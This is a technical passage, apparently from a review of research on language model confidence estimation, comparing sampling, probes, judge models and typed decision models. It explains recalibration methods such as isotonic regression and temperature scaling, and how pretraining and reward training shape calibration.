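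It also matters when the user asks for the confidence score. If the model states its confidence before answering, the score can only apply to the question, since there is no answer yet. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared confidence before and after answering for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, after being told not to solve it. It then tried to solve the problem in a separate prompt. Finally, it received the problem together with its own solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

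| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

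Kale concludes that confidence stated afterwards is generally better. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because only one change in AUROC is clearly larger than its margin of error. That change is the rise for Claude in mathematics, where the earlier estimate had been no better than chance. On logic puzzles, seeing the solution made GPT-5.4's confidence much better calibrated and Claude's much worse. Seeing a written-out solution may make a model more confident whether or not the solution is right, but these figures can't show whether that happened here.

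### Repeated sampling

Sampling methods use the model's other answers to the same question as evidence. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, with some randomness in how the software picks tokens, and gets these replies:

- "Canberra" four times
- "The capital is Canberra" twice
- "Sydney" three times
- "Melbourne" once

The first step is to group the replies by meaning. One method uses a classifier to check whether two replies imply each other, and another uses a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. Sampling agreement then scores each answer by its group's share of the replies. Here six replies are in the "Canberra" group, three in "Sydney" and one in "Melbourne", so the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

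*Semantic entropy* measures instead how widely the replies scatter over the groups:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of replies in group k. For the ten replies, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning and ln 10 = 2.30 if they had ten different ones. Without the grouping step, the two wordings of "Canberra" would count as a disagreement and the entropy would be 1.28.

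Semantic entropy can distinguish cases that sampling agreement scores the same. If the four replies other than "Canberra" had all been "Sydney", the agreement score for "Canberra" would still be 0.6, but the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.67. If they had named four different cities, the entropy would rise to 1.23. However, semantic entropy is a single value for the whole question, so it is 0.90 whether the software returns "Canberra" or "Sydney", while sampling agreement gives the two answers different scores.

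Both methods work with text alone, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer, plus the compute for comparing the replies. Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. If the model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time on average, "Canberra" will appear in fewer than four or more than eight of ten samples about one time in ten. The score also depends on how much randomness is used in sampling. Without any, the replies are usually identical, so every answer scores 1. A mistake that the model repeats in every sample also scores 1.

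Agreement can also be too low because some questions have several correct answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of naming one person who won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. A model that alternates between them is never wrong, but each answer gets a score of about 0.5.

To measure the effect, they built 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, drawn from the same kinds of knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, as expected when more answers count as right. Its average sampling agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Agreement was therefore about 3 points higher than accuracy on questions with one correct answer and 26 points lower on those with six. P(True) fell only from 79.2% to 75.4%, presumably because it measures confidence in one answer,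 regardless of how many others are correct.

Agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more of the valid answers and spread their replies across them. If so, the problem will get worse as models improve.

Confidence is harder still to score on a set of questions with different numbers of correct answers, because a low score may mean either a probable error or a choice among correct answers. AUROC fell for most methods as the mixture grew more varied. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only that of the most common one. The sum is high when a few answers hold most of the probability, and they report that it beats existing methods on mixed questions without doing worse on ordinary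 ones. But the sum describes the question rather than any single answer, so it can't by itself distinguish a model that splits its replies between two right answers from one that splits them between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Probes

A probe takes its evidence from the model's internal activations, which form a long list of numbers for each token.

The probe in the study by Alves and Vermeersch is a very simple classifier. It takes the 2,304 activations from the model's last layer at the final token of the answer, rescales them to a common range, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant. A standard function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Alves and Vermeersch fitted the probe on about 75,000 automatically graded answers. Collecting the activations for all their questions took six hours on one graphics processor, and fitting took under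 two minutes. Scoring a new answer takes almost no computation.

Whether a probe scores the answer or only the question depends on which token's activations it uses. In most language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the text before it. A probe's score at the last token of the question therefore can't reflect the answer that follows, while its score at the last token of the answer can reflect both the question and the whole answer.

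Xia and colleagues tested a probe of each kind. The question probe, called P(IK) for "I know", was the method with a sensitivity of 0.00. On PopQA it still had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, close to the figures for the simulated score that used only difficulty. It also had the best average rank of all ten methods across all measures. The answer probe, SAPLMA, had a higher AUROC on PopQA, at 0.88, and a sensitivity of 0.10. Its ECE was worse, at 0.14, so choosing between the two probes by ECE would favor P(IK), whose score cannot depend on the answer.

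Probes need thousands of graded answers and access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give for closed models. They are also trained on particular datasets, so their accuracy on other kinds of questions is uncertain.

### Separate judging models

A separate judge needs only text, so it can score the answers of a closed model. The judge may be a second language model that receives the question and answer and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. This requires another generation, which is longer if the judge explains its reasoning first. The judge can catch an error only if it has more knowledge or better reasoning than the first model, or a source to check against.

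A classifier trained on graded answers can also act as the judge, and it needs less computation. Alves and Vermeersch built three of these. A small text model converts the source passage, the question and the answer into lists of numbers, and the classifier uses them to predict whether the answer is correct. Such a classifier may learn to detect hard questions instead of wrong answers. Xia and colleagues' own text classifier had a sensitivity of only 0.07 on both SciQ and PopQA, which is consistent with this problem but doesn't prove it.

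### Typed decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presents it as a component for software that has to make many small decisions. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), other companies and researchers released similar systems within weeks. People call them *typed decision models* or System One models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking.

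*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. The caller supplies a state s, such as a customer's message and account record, a question q, and a list of allowed outcomes c₁, …, c_K. The model returns a probability for each outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. "Typed" refers to the form of the question, which can be a choice among options, a yes or no, or a grade on an ordered scale. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the example of a company's software that asks whether a customer wants a refund and goes ahead only if the confidence is above, say, 85%.

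Verbalized confidence is a number that a chat model writes as text, whereas a typed decision model computes a probability for every option in a single pass (*Our Own Jev*, 2026). Laya, an open model of this kind, places a marker in front of each option, and a small network turns the model's activations at each marker into a score for that option.

A single pass is fast. Every open model that Li and colleagues tested answered within 0.3 seconds per task on one graphics processor, tens of times faster than two OpenAI reasoning models. A typed decision model can estimate confidence in another model's answer. The caller supplies the question and that answer as the state and asks whether the answer is correct. The probability of "yes" is the confidence score.

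Jev can only return answers from the caller's list, which is the only sense in which Almeida's claim that it can't hallucinate is true. It can still pick the wrong option, as Tom's Hardware points out. It can also fail because the list omits the right answer. If a caller asks for the capital of Australia and offers only Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the three probabilities still add up to 1, so at least one wrong answer gets a probability of a third or more.

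Li and colleagues tested this by showing models each question twice, once with the correct option removed, and obtaining a separate probability that the list contained a correct answer. For detecting the incomplete lists, this probability was almost useless in some of the 18 typed decision models and reached an AUROC of about 0.9 in the best. A model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of how well it detected them. Shuffling the options could also change a model's answer. Most of the models usually kept the same answer, but four were clearly less stable, and Laya was by far the least stable.

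These models' calibration depends on the task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 multiple-choice answers, but 0.168 in one yes-or-no setting where the model gave "yes" too much probability. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found Jev overconfident on every medical question set, by 6 to 14 points. On one set of diagnosis questions, its ECE was similar to that of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, but its AUROC was lower (0.645 against 0.768).

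### Six kinds of score on one model's answers

Alves and Vermeersch compared most of these families on the same 10,705 questions, of which the small Gemma model answered 81% correctly. They left out sampling because of the compute it requires. They then applied the same estimators, without refitting them, to six question sets not used in training.

| Estimator | Access needed | AUROC | AUROC on new question sets | ECE | Resolution |
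|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.064 |
| Token probabilities, answer only | Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.051 |
| Text classifiers (three versions) | Text | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.23–0.30 | about 0.06 |
| Typed decision model (Laya) | Text | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| Gemma judging its own answer in a second call | Text | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.029 |
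| Confidence that Gemma stated with the answer | Text | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.012 |

The three estimators with the lowest ECE are the three worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's stated confidence took only 8 distinct values and stayed near the average accuracy, much like the verbalized labels in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. Laya had the same ECE, but its scores covered a continuous range and matched the observed accuracy across it. Measured by resolution, they still separated right answers from wrong ones less than half as well as the probe's scores.

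That calibration doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the same version of Laya on English commands to a voice assistant and found an ECE of 0.232, with scores that were too low.

The probe's lead is well established for questions whose answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. About 98.5% of the answers in this comparison come from SQuAD, a dataset of such questions. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and supplies no passage, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the judge 0.66, but the sample is too small to show which is better. The judge was also a 2-billion-parameter model grading its own answers, so a stronger judge might do much better. The probe's lead is consistent with the result that SAPLMA, also a probe on the answer's last token, had the highest AUROC of the ten methods on both SciQ and PopQA.

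The weighting of the training data and the grading of answers both raise the probe's ECE. The training data contained about three correct answers for every wrong one, so Alves and Vermeersch balanced them by giving each correct answer a third of the weight. A probe trained this way tends to give odds that are a third of the true odds. For example, an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1, but the probe gives it odds of 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. Grading widens the gap between the probe's scores and the share of answers marked correct. Training questions had one reference answer each, while test questions had 1.7 on average, so answers passed more easily in the test. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference as well, the probe's reliability error fell by about half.

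## Correcting confidence scores after training

Estimator C would be as good as B if its 0.99 were 0.95 and its 0.92 were 0.45. Anyone with enough graded answers can make this change without touching the model. *Recalibration* means fitting a function on graded answers that turns raw scores into calibrated ones. It takes four steps:

1. Collect answers to the kind of question the system will face, with a raw score and a grade for each.
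2. On part of this data, fit a function that takes a raw score and estimates how often answers with that score are correct.
3. Apply the function to the remaining answers and measure calibration there.
4. If the result is good enough, pass every new answer's score through the function.

The check on fresh answers is essential, because some of these functions always look perfect on the data used to fit them. Accurate grades matter too. Exact match marks many correct answers as wrong, so a function fitted on its grades would make the scores too low.

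### Four functions

*Histogram binning* divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. If a bin holds 100 graded answers and its true accuracy is 80%, the estimated share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. Ten bins therefore need roughly 1,000 answers for that precision, and more if the scores cluster. Binning can also erase useful differences between scores. With ten bins of equal width, C's two scores share a bin, so both become 0.80 and C turns into A. With twenty bins, they would fall in different bins and C would become B.

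*Isotonic regression* lets the data decide where the steps go. Among all functions that never fall as the score rises, it picks the one that minimizes

Σ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the raw score of answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and averages them. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third is lower than the second, so the algorithm averages them and gets 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same procedure for their reliability diagrams.

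The example also shows the danger of fitting the function to few answers, since it gives the top two a score of 1, meaning certainty, based on only two successes. The ECE on the five answers is 0, as it always is when isotonic regression is evaluated on the data used to fit it, because each step's height is the accuracy of the answers on that step.

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two parameters. It converts the raw score s to log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), and computes

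f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The parameter a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and b shifts them. Software usually chooses both by minimizing the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the function assigned to the actual outcome. Fitting two parameters takes far less data than fitting ten bins, but it can only produce curves of one family. C has only two scores to correct, so a = 1.46 and b = −3.77 turn it into B exactly. With many different scores, an exact fit is unlikely. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so anyone recalibrating stated confidence must first lower answers of "100%" to a value such as 0.99.

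*Temperature scaling* has a single parameter, the temperature T. For two outcomes, it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Temperatures above 1 pull every score towards 0.5, while those below 1 push scores away from it. No temperature can move a score across 0.5, so C's 0.92 cannot become 0.45. The temperature that minimises negative log-likelihood for C is about 2.28.

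The table shows what each method does to C, assuming that new answers follow the same pattern as the graded ones.

| Method | Parameters | C's scores afterwards | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.99 and 0.92 | 0.169 | 0.828 |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | 10 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Isotonic regression | Set by the data | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.828 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.828 |
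| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.88 and 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.828 |

### Temperature applied to logits

Temperature scaling usually works one step earlier, before there are any probabilities. A neural network first computes a number called a *logit* for each option. It then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T is normally 1. Take two options with logits of 4 and 0. At T = 1, the first option's probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.982. At T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881. The first option is still the favourite, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which one is largest. A classifier that always picks its favourite therefore keeps the same answers and the same accuracy.

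Temperature scaling became popular through Guo and colleagues, who tested several corrections on image and document classifiers. They found that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that calibration could get worse even while accuracy improved. Using a single temperature was the simplest and fastest of the corrections, and they were surprised that it was often the most effective.

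A fitted temperature can fail on new data. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) points out that it helps only to the extent that it is close to the best temperature for the new answers, and that one parameter is limited in how much it can correct a badly calibrated model. The paper recommends a *Venn-Abers predictor* instead. For each new answer, this method fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the answer were correct and once as if it were wrong. The gap between the two results shows how much the estimate depends on one example. The method's guarantee relies on new questions resembling the graded ones, so the paper goes too far in stating that it always gives optimal calibration, whatever the temperature.

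### What recalibration cannot change

None of these functions can turn A into B, because A's scores are all equal. Separating A's right answers from its wrong ones would require new information about the answers, such as repeated samples or a probe's output.

The same limit applies to estimators with many different scores. A strictly increasing function doesn't change the ranking of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. It also keeps the answers in the same groups, so the resolution stays the same. A function that merges groups can lower the resolution but never raise it.

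Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties, although it never reverses the order of a pair. In the example with five answers, the raw scores rank the correct answer higher in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, for an AUROC of 0.83. The merge turns the sixth pair into a tie, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. This small gain comes from the data used for fitting, and on new answers a tie may just as well remove a real difference between scores.

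Applying a temperature T to logits can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has two options, with logits of 2 and 0, and another has eleven options, one with a logit of 5 and ten with logits of 0. At T = 1, the top options have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.94, so the answer to the second question ranks higher. At T = 2, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.55, which reverses the order. The higher temperature gives each weak option a little more probability, and the second question has ten of them. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, so this effect can be large.

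### Recalibration on mathematical questions

Ma and colleagues tested recalibration on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of maths problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. They fitted the recalibration functions on 700 to 7,473 graded answers per set and tested them on 300 to 1,319 others. One raw score, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, was too high for every model on every set. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48.

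Here are the results for two of the models. The last column is the Brier score of an estimator that always reports the model's accuracy on the test set.

| Model and questions | Raw ECE | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature | Raw Brier | Brier, temperature | Brier, base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.606 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
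| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Measured by ECE, correcting confidence scores after training works very well. For Llama on GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced ECE by 90% and temperature scaling reduced it by 85%. Isotonic regression beat temperature scaling in all fifteen combinations of model and question set, which makes sense because it can fit curves that a single temperature can't.

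The Brier scores are much less impressive. After temperature scaling, Llama's Brier score on GSMHard was only about 4% lower than that of an estimator that reports 35% for every answer. Qwen's Brier scores were no better than the base rate's on either set. Its raw confidence scores were nearly all close to 1, so after recalibration they were very similar to estimator A's.

For P(True), where the model judges its own answer, Ma and colleagues compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling, and neither was clearly better. In one case, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.076, although this could be chance. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, the fitted value of a in Platt scaling was −0.30. A negative a reverses the ranking, so answers with higher raw scores get lower corrected ones. The ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032, so the reversal can't be detected from the ECE alone.

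Ma and colleagues also varied the number of graded answers for Llama-3.1-8B. As few as 50 brought a large improvement on all three sets, and the hard set needed the fewest. They attribute this to overconfidence showing up only in wrong answers. Fifty random answers from this model contain about 9 errors on GSM8K and about 32 on GSMHard. They suggest including more wrong answers when labels are scarce. This could save a lot of grading, but without a correction for the altered mix, the function will underestimate accuracy.

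A function fitted on one dataset may worsen calibration on another. When Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama's answers on GSM8K and applied it to GSMHard, the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.413. When they fitted it on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.355. Llama is right 35% of the time on GSMHard, so a function fitted there lowers scores sharply, which is wrong for GSM8K, where Llama is right 82% of the time.

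Moving a function between models can be even worse. The temperature fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K was 3.90. Applying it to Llama on the same questions gave an ECE of 0.824, far worse than leaving Llama's scores unchanged. That ECE equals Llama's accuracy on those questions, so the scores must have been close to 0. The temperature had presumably spread the probability over so many tokens that the chosen ones had almost none left.

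### What is different about language models

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer in a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are pieces of text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) therefore distinguishes *next-token calibration* from *semantic calibration*, which concerns answers to questions. A temperature that corrects next-token calibration may not correct semantic calibration, because an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings.

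Longer answers make the problem worse because small corrections to each token's probability multiply. If a higher temperature lowers each of twenty tokens from 0.98 to 0.95, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.67 to 0.36. The size of the correction therefore depends on the number of tokens in the answer. Graders also usually judge only the finished answer, so individual tokens in a long chain of reasoning have no correctness labels.

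Fitting a temperature requires the model's logits, which are unavailable when its API returns only text. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and histogram binning still work, because they need only a score and a grade for each answer. The score can be the model's stated confidence or its sampling agreement. But if a model's stated confidence takes only eight different values, as Gemma's did in the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch, the corrected score can take at most eight values.

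Temperature is also a setting that people adjust by hand to make a model's text more or less varied. Raising it makes repeated answers agree less often. If an operator fits a recalibration function to sampling agreement and later changes the temperature, the raw scores will change and the function will no longer fit.

### One temperature or many

A single temperature adjusts every token and every question in the same way, though a model may be far too confident on one question and about right on another. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, proposed using a small added network to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal activations. They designed the method for models trained on human ratings, since that training can damage calibration unevenly. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to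 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a temperature for each task instead of each token. It trains a small network on graded data from several tasks, and the network then predicts a temperature for a new task from its questions alone. This makes it useful when the new task has no graded answers.

More recently, Lamb and colleagues found that the extra flexibility can worsen calibration. They compared a single fitted temperature with adaptive temperature scaling and with a version of Platt scaling with two parameters for every token in the vocabulary. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three question sets: TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which supply no source text, and SQuAD, which does. They fitted each method on about 60,000 questions per set by making the reference answers' tokens more probable.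 They chose settings by Brier score on 2,000 other questions and tested on 2,000 more.

For each test question, they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning and computed seven kinds of confidence for the groups. The table shows the calibration error on Natural Questions for sampling agreement, the simplest of the seven. This error is computed like ECE, but with bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

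| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature, worse of two | 0.356 | 0.487 | 0.300 |
| Fixed temperature, better of two | 0.158 | 0.319 | 0.087 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.057 | 0.155 | 0.055 |
| Platt scaling per token | 0.168 | 0.314 | 0.112 |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 0.149 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

A single fitted temperature clearly worked best for all three models, with fitted values of 2.00, 2.41 and 1.70. The two flexible methods did no better overall than a well-chosen fixed temperature. Earlier studies had used fixed temperatures of 1.0 or 0.5.

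Fitting the temperature improves on an unmodified model, which has a temperature of 1.0, but the size of the improvement is less certain because two labels in the results may be swapped. Lamb and colleagues list worse results under a fixed temperature of 1.0 than under 0.5. This is odd, because a lower temperature makes samples agree more, and agreement was already too high. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 for several kinds of confidence. Those results should match the unmodified model's, but most are close to the ones listed under 0.5. If the labels are swapped, the error for an unmodified Llama was 0.158, not 0.356.

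It also often improved discrimination, which relabelling alone can't do. For Qwen on SQuAD, the AUROC of sampling agreement rose from 0.618 with the better fixed temperature to 0.726. This is probably because the new temperature changes the samples themselves. At a low temperature, a model may repeat both a solid answer and a shaky one ten times. At a higher temperature, it gives alternatives to the shaky answer more often, so agreement better indicates which answers are wrong. But for Ministral on Natural Questions, the AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.728.

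The correction can also worsen calibration that was already good. On SQuAD, the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly and were well calibrated before the correction. The fitted temperature raised Ministral's calibration error to 0.104, compared with 0.060 and 0.081 for the two fixed temperatures, and worsened Llama's Brier score. The fitting aimed to make the reference answers' tokens more probable, which is different from making agreement among sampled answers match accuracy.

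Lamb and colleagues think that adaptive temperature scaling failed because it overfitted to filler, meaning common words and punctuation. Filler far outnumbers the words that carry an answer's meaning, so a network with millions of parameters can do very well in training by adjusting the temperature for filler. They report that the adaptive method's training loss often came close to zero, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but better results on meanings. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they didn't measure how much of the improvement in training came from filler.

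Their test also made little use of the adaptive method's main advantage, which is that it can vary the temperature. They fitted every method separately for each model and question set, so the questions in each fit were fairly alike and one temperature could suit most of them. Xie and colleagues fitted theirs on a general set of training examples and tested it on other benchmarks. The single temperature is the better choice for short factual questions with plenty of data from the same source, but the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a system that gets many kinds of questions.

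## How training makes or spoils calibration

Recalibration has to start from the scores that training produces. Those scores tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after post-training, largely because the two stages optimize different things.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This penalty is called the *log loss*, and its average is the negative log-likelihood that people minimize when they fit Platt scaling. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

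Like the Brier score, log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a true probability q and the model gives it c. The expected loss is

L(c) = −q ln c − (1 − q) ln(1 − c),

and its slope is (c − q) / (c(1 − c)). The slope is negative when c is below q and positive when c is above it, so the loss is lowest at c = q. If "Paris" comes next 70% of the time in some context, a model that gives it 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. Giving it 0.9 raises the loss to 0.76, and 0.99 raises it to 1.39.

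The same holds for a whole vocabulary of tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) notes that the average log loss equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. That measure is zero only when the two match. However, the model is matching text, which contains popular mistakes.

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, so this argument alone doesn't explain why real models should be calibrated. A better explanation is that miscalibration is easy to fix. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to events that happen 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by assigning them 0.6 instead, without learning anything new about them. A long training run should make corrections this simple.

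The image classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found to be overconfident look like a counterexample. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between these classifiers and language models to when training stops. People who train classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss on fresh data has started to rise, while people who train language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

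### From tokens to meanings

Calibration over tokens doesn't guarantee calibration over answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.7 each. Of these, 900 are filler, such as commas and articles, and 73% of them turn out to be the next token. The other 100 state the answer to a question, and only 43% of them are right. That makes 657 + 43 = 700 right out of 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated over these tokens, but it is overconfident by 27 percentage points on the answers.

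Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether pretrained models, called *base models*, are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group as the model's answer. The confidence score was that group's share of the responses. A model is *semantically calibrated* if these scores match its accuracy, so that answers with a 70% share, for example, are correct 70% of the time.

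Their explanation for why this could happen extends the argument about easy improvements. Suppose when the largest group has 70% of the probability, its answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every response in that group by 6/7 and the probability of every other response by 4/3, which would lower the group's share to 60%. The loss would rise by ln(7/6) = 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the group is right, and fall by ln(4/3) = 0.288 on the other 40%. On average it would fall by 0.023 per question.

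Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. Whether it is easy depends on whether the model can predict its own answer before writing the first token. The prediction matters because, to give "Paris" less often, the model has to change how often it opens with "It's" or "The capital", and those openings lead to other answers too. They prove only weaker versions of the claims about what pretraining finds and what makes an adjustment easy to learn.

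The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, because that training doesn't optimize log loss. It also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons in writing before answering, since the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

The tests comprised more than 650 experiments on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

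Written reasoning spoiled calibration on the maths problems even in base models, but it made them underconfident. If 60% of a model's attempts at a question reach the right answer and the rest go wrong in different ways, the most common answer has a confidence of only 0.6, even though the most common answer may be right on almost every question of that kind.

As a further check, the researchers trained small additions to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier to learn, as the theory requires.

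The theory applies to questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. It also does not guarantee discrimination. If a calibrated model gave its top answer the same share on every question, as estimator A does, there would be none of these adjustments left to make.

### Why rewards push probabilities to extremes

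In *reinforcement learning*, the software samples answers from the model, scores them, and changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and the first of two candidate answers is right for 60% of them. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

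0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

The expected reward is highest when p, the probability that the model gives the first answer, is 1, whereas log loss is lowest at p = 0.6. Training on the reward therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer every time. The model then gets more questions right, but its sampling agreement is 100% on answers that are right 60% of the time.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate one training step by multiplying each response's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. They use the formula only for a single step, but repeating it shows how training can concentrate probability on one answer. If η = 1 and the first of two answers earns 0.2 more reward on average than the second, each step multiplies the first answer's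 odds by 1.22, and twenty steps raise its probability from 50% to 98%. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which slows this shift.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. It minimizes

−ln σ(β ln(r_w / r_l)),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability and β is a setting. The ratio r_w shows how many times more probable the preferred answer has become since this training began, and r_l shows the same for the rejected answer.

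This is also a log loss, but Xie, Liu and Yao point out that it fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, not the probability of producing it. If raters prefer an answer 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when β ln(r_w / r_l) = ln 9. With β = 0.05, the value in their experiment, the odds of the preferred answer against the other would have to grow by a factor of 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, to reach that minimum. Training stops long before that, but it pushes the odds in that direction throughout.

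The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the report for the finding that this harm occurs even when accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The base model and a version trained further on example answers, using log loss, were fairly well calibrated, but a version that went through DPO after that training was clearly miscalibrated.

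The chat format may cause some of the miscalibration seen in post-trained models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested these models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that the surrounding text can drastically change the confidence score for the same answer.

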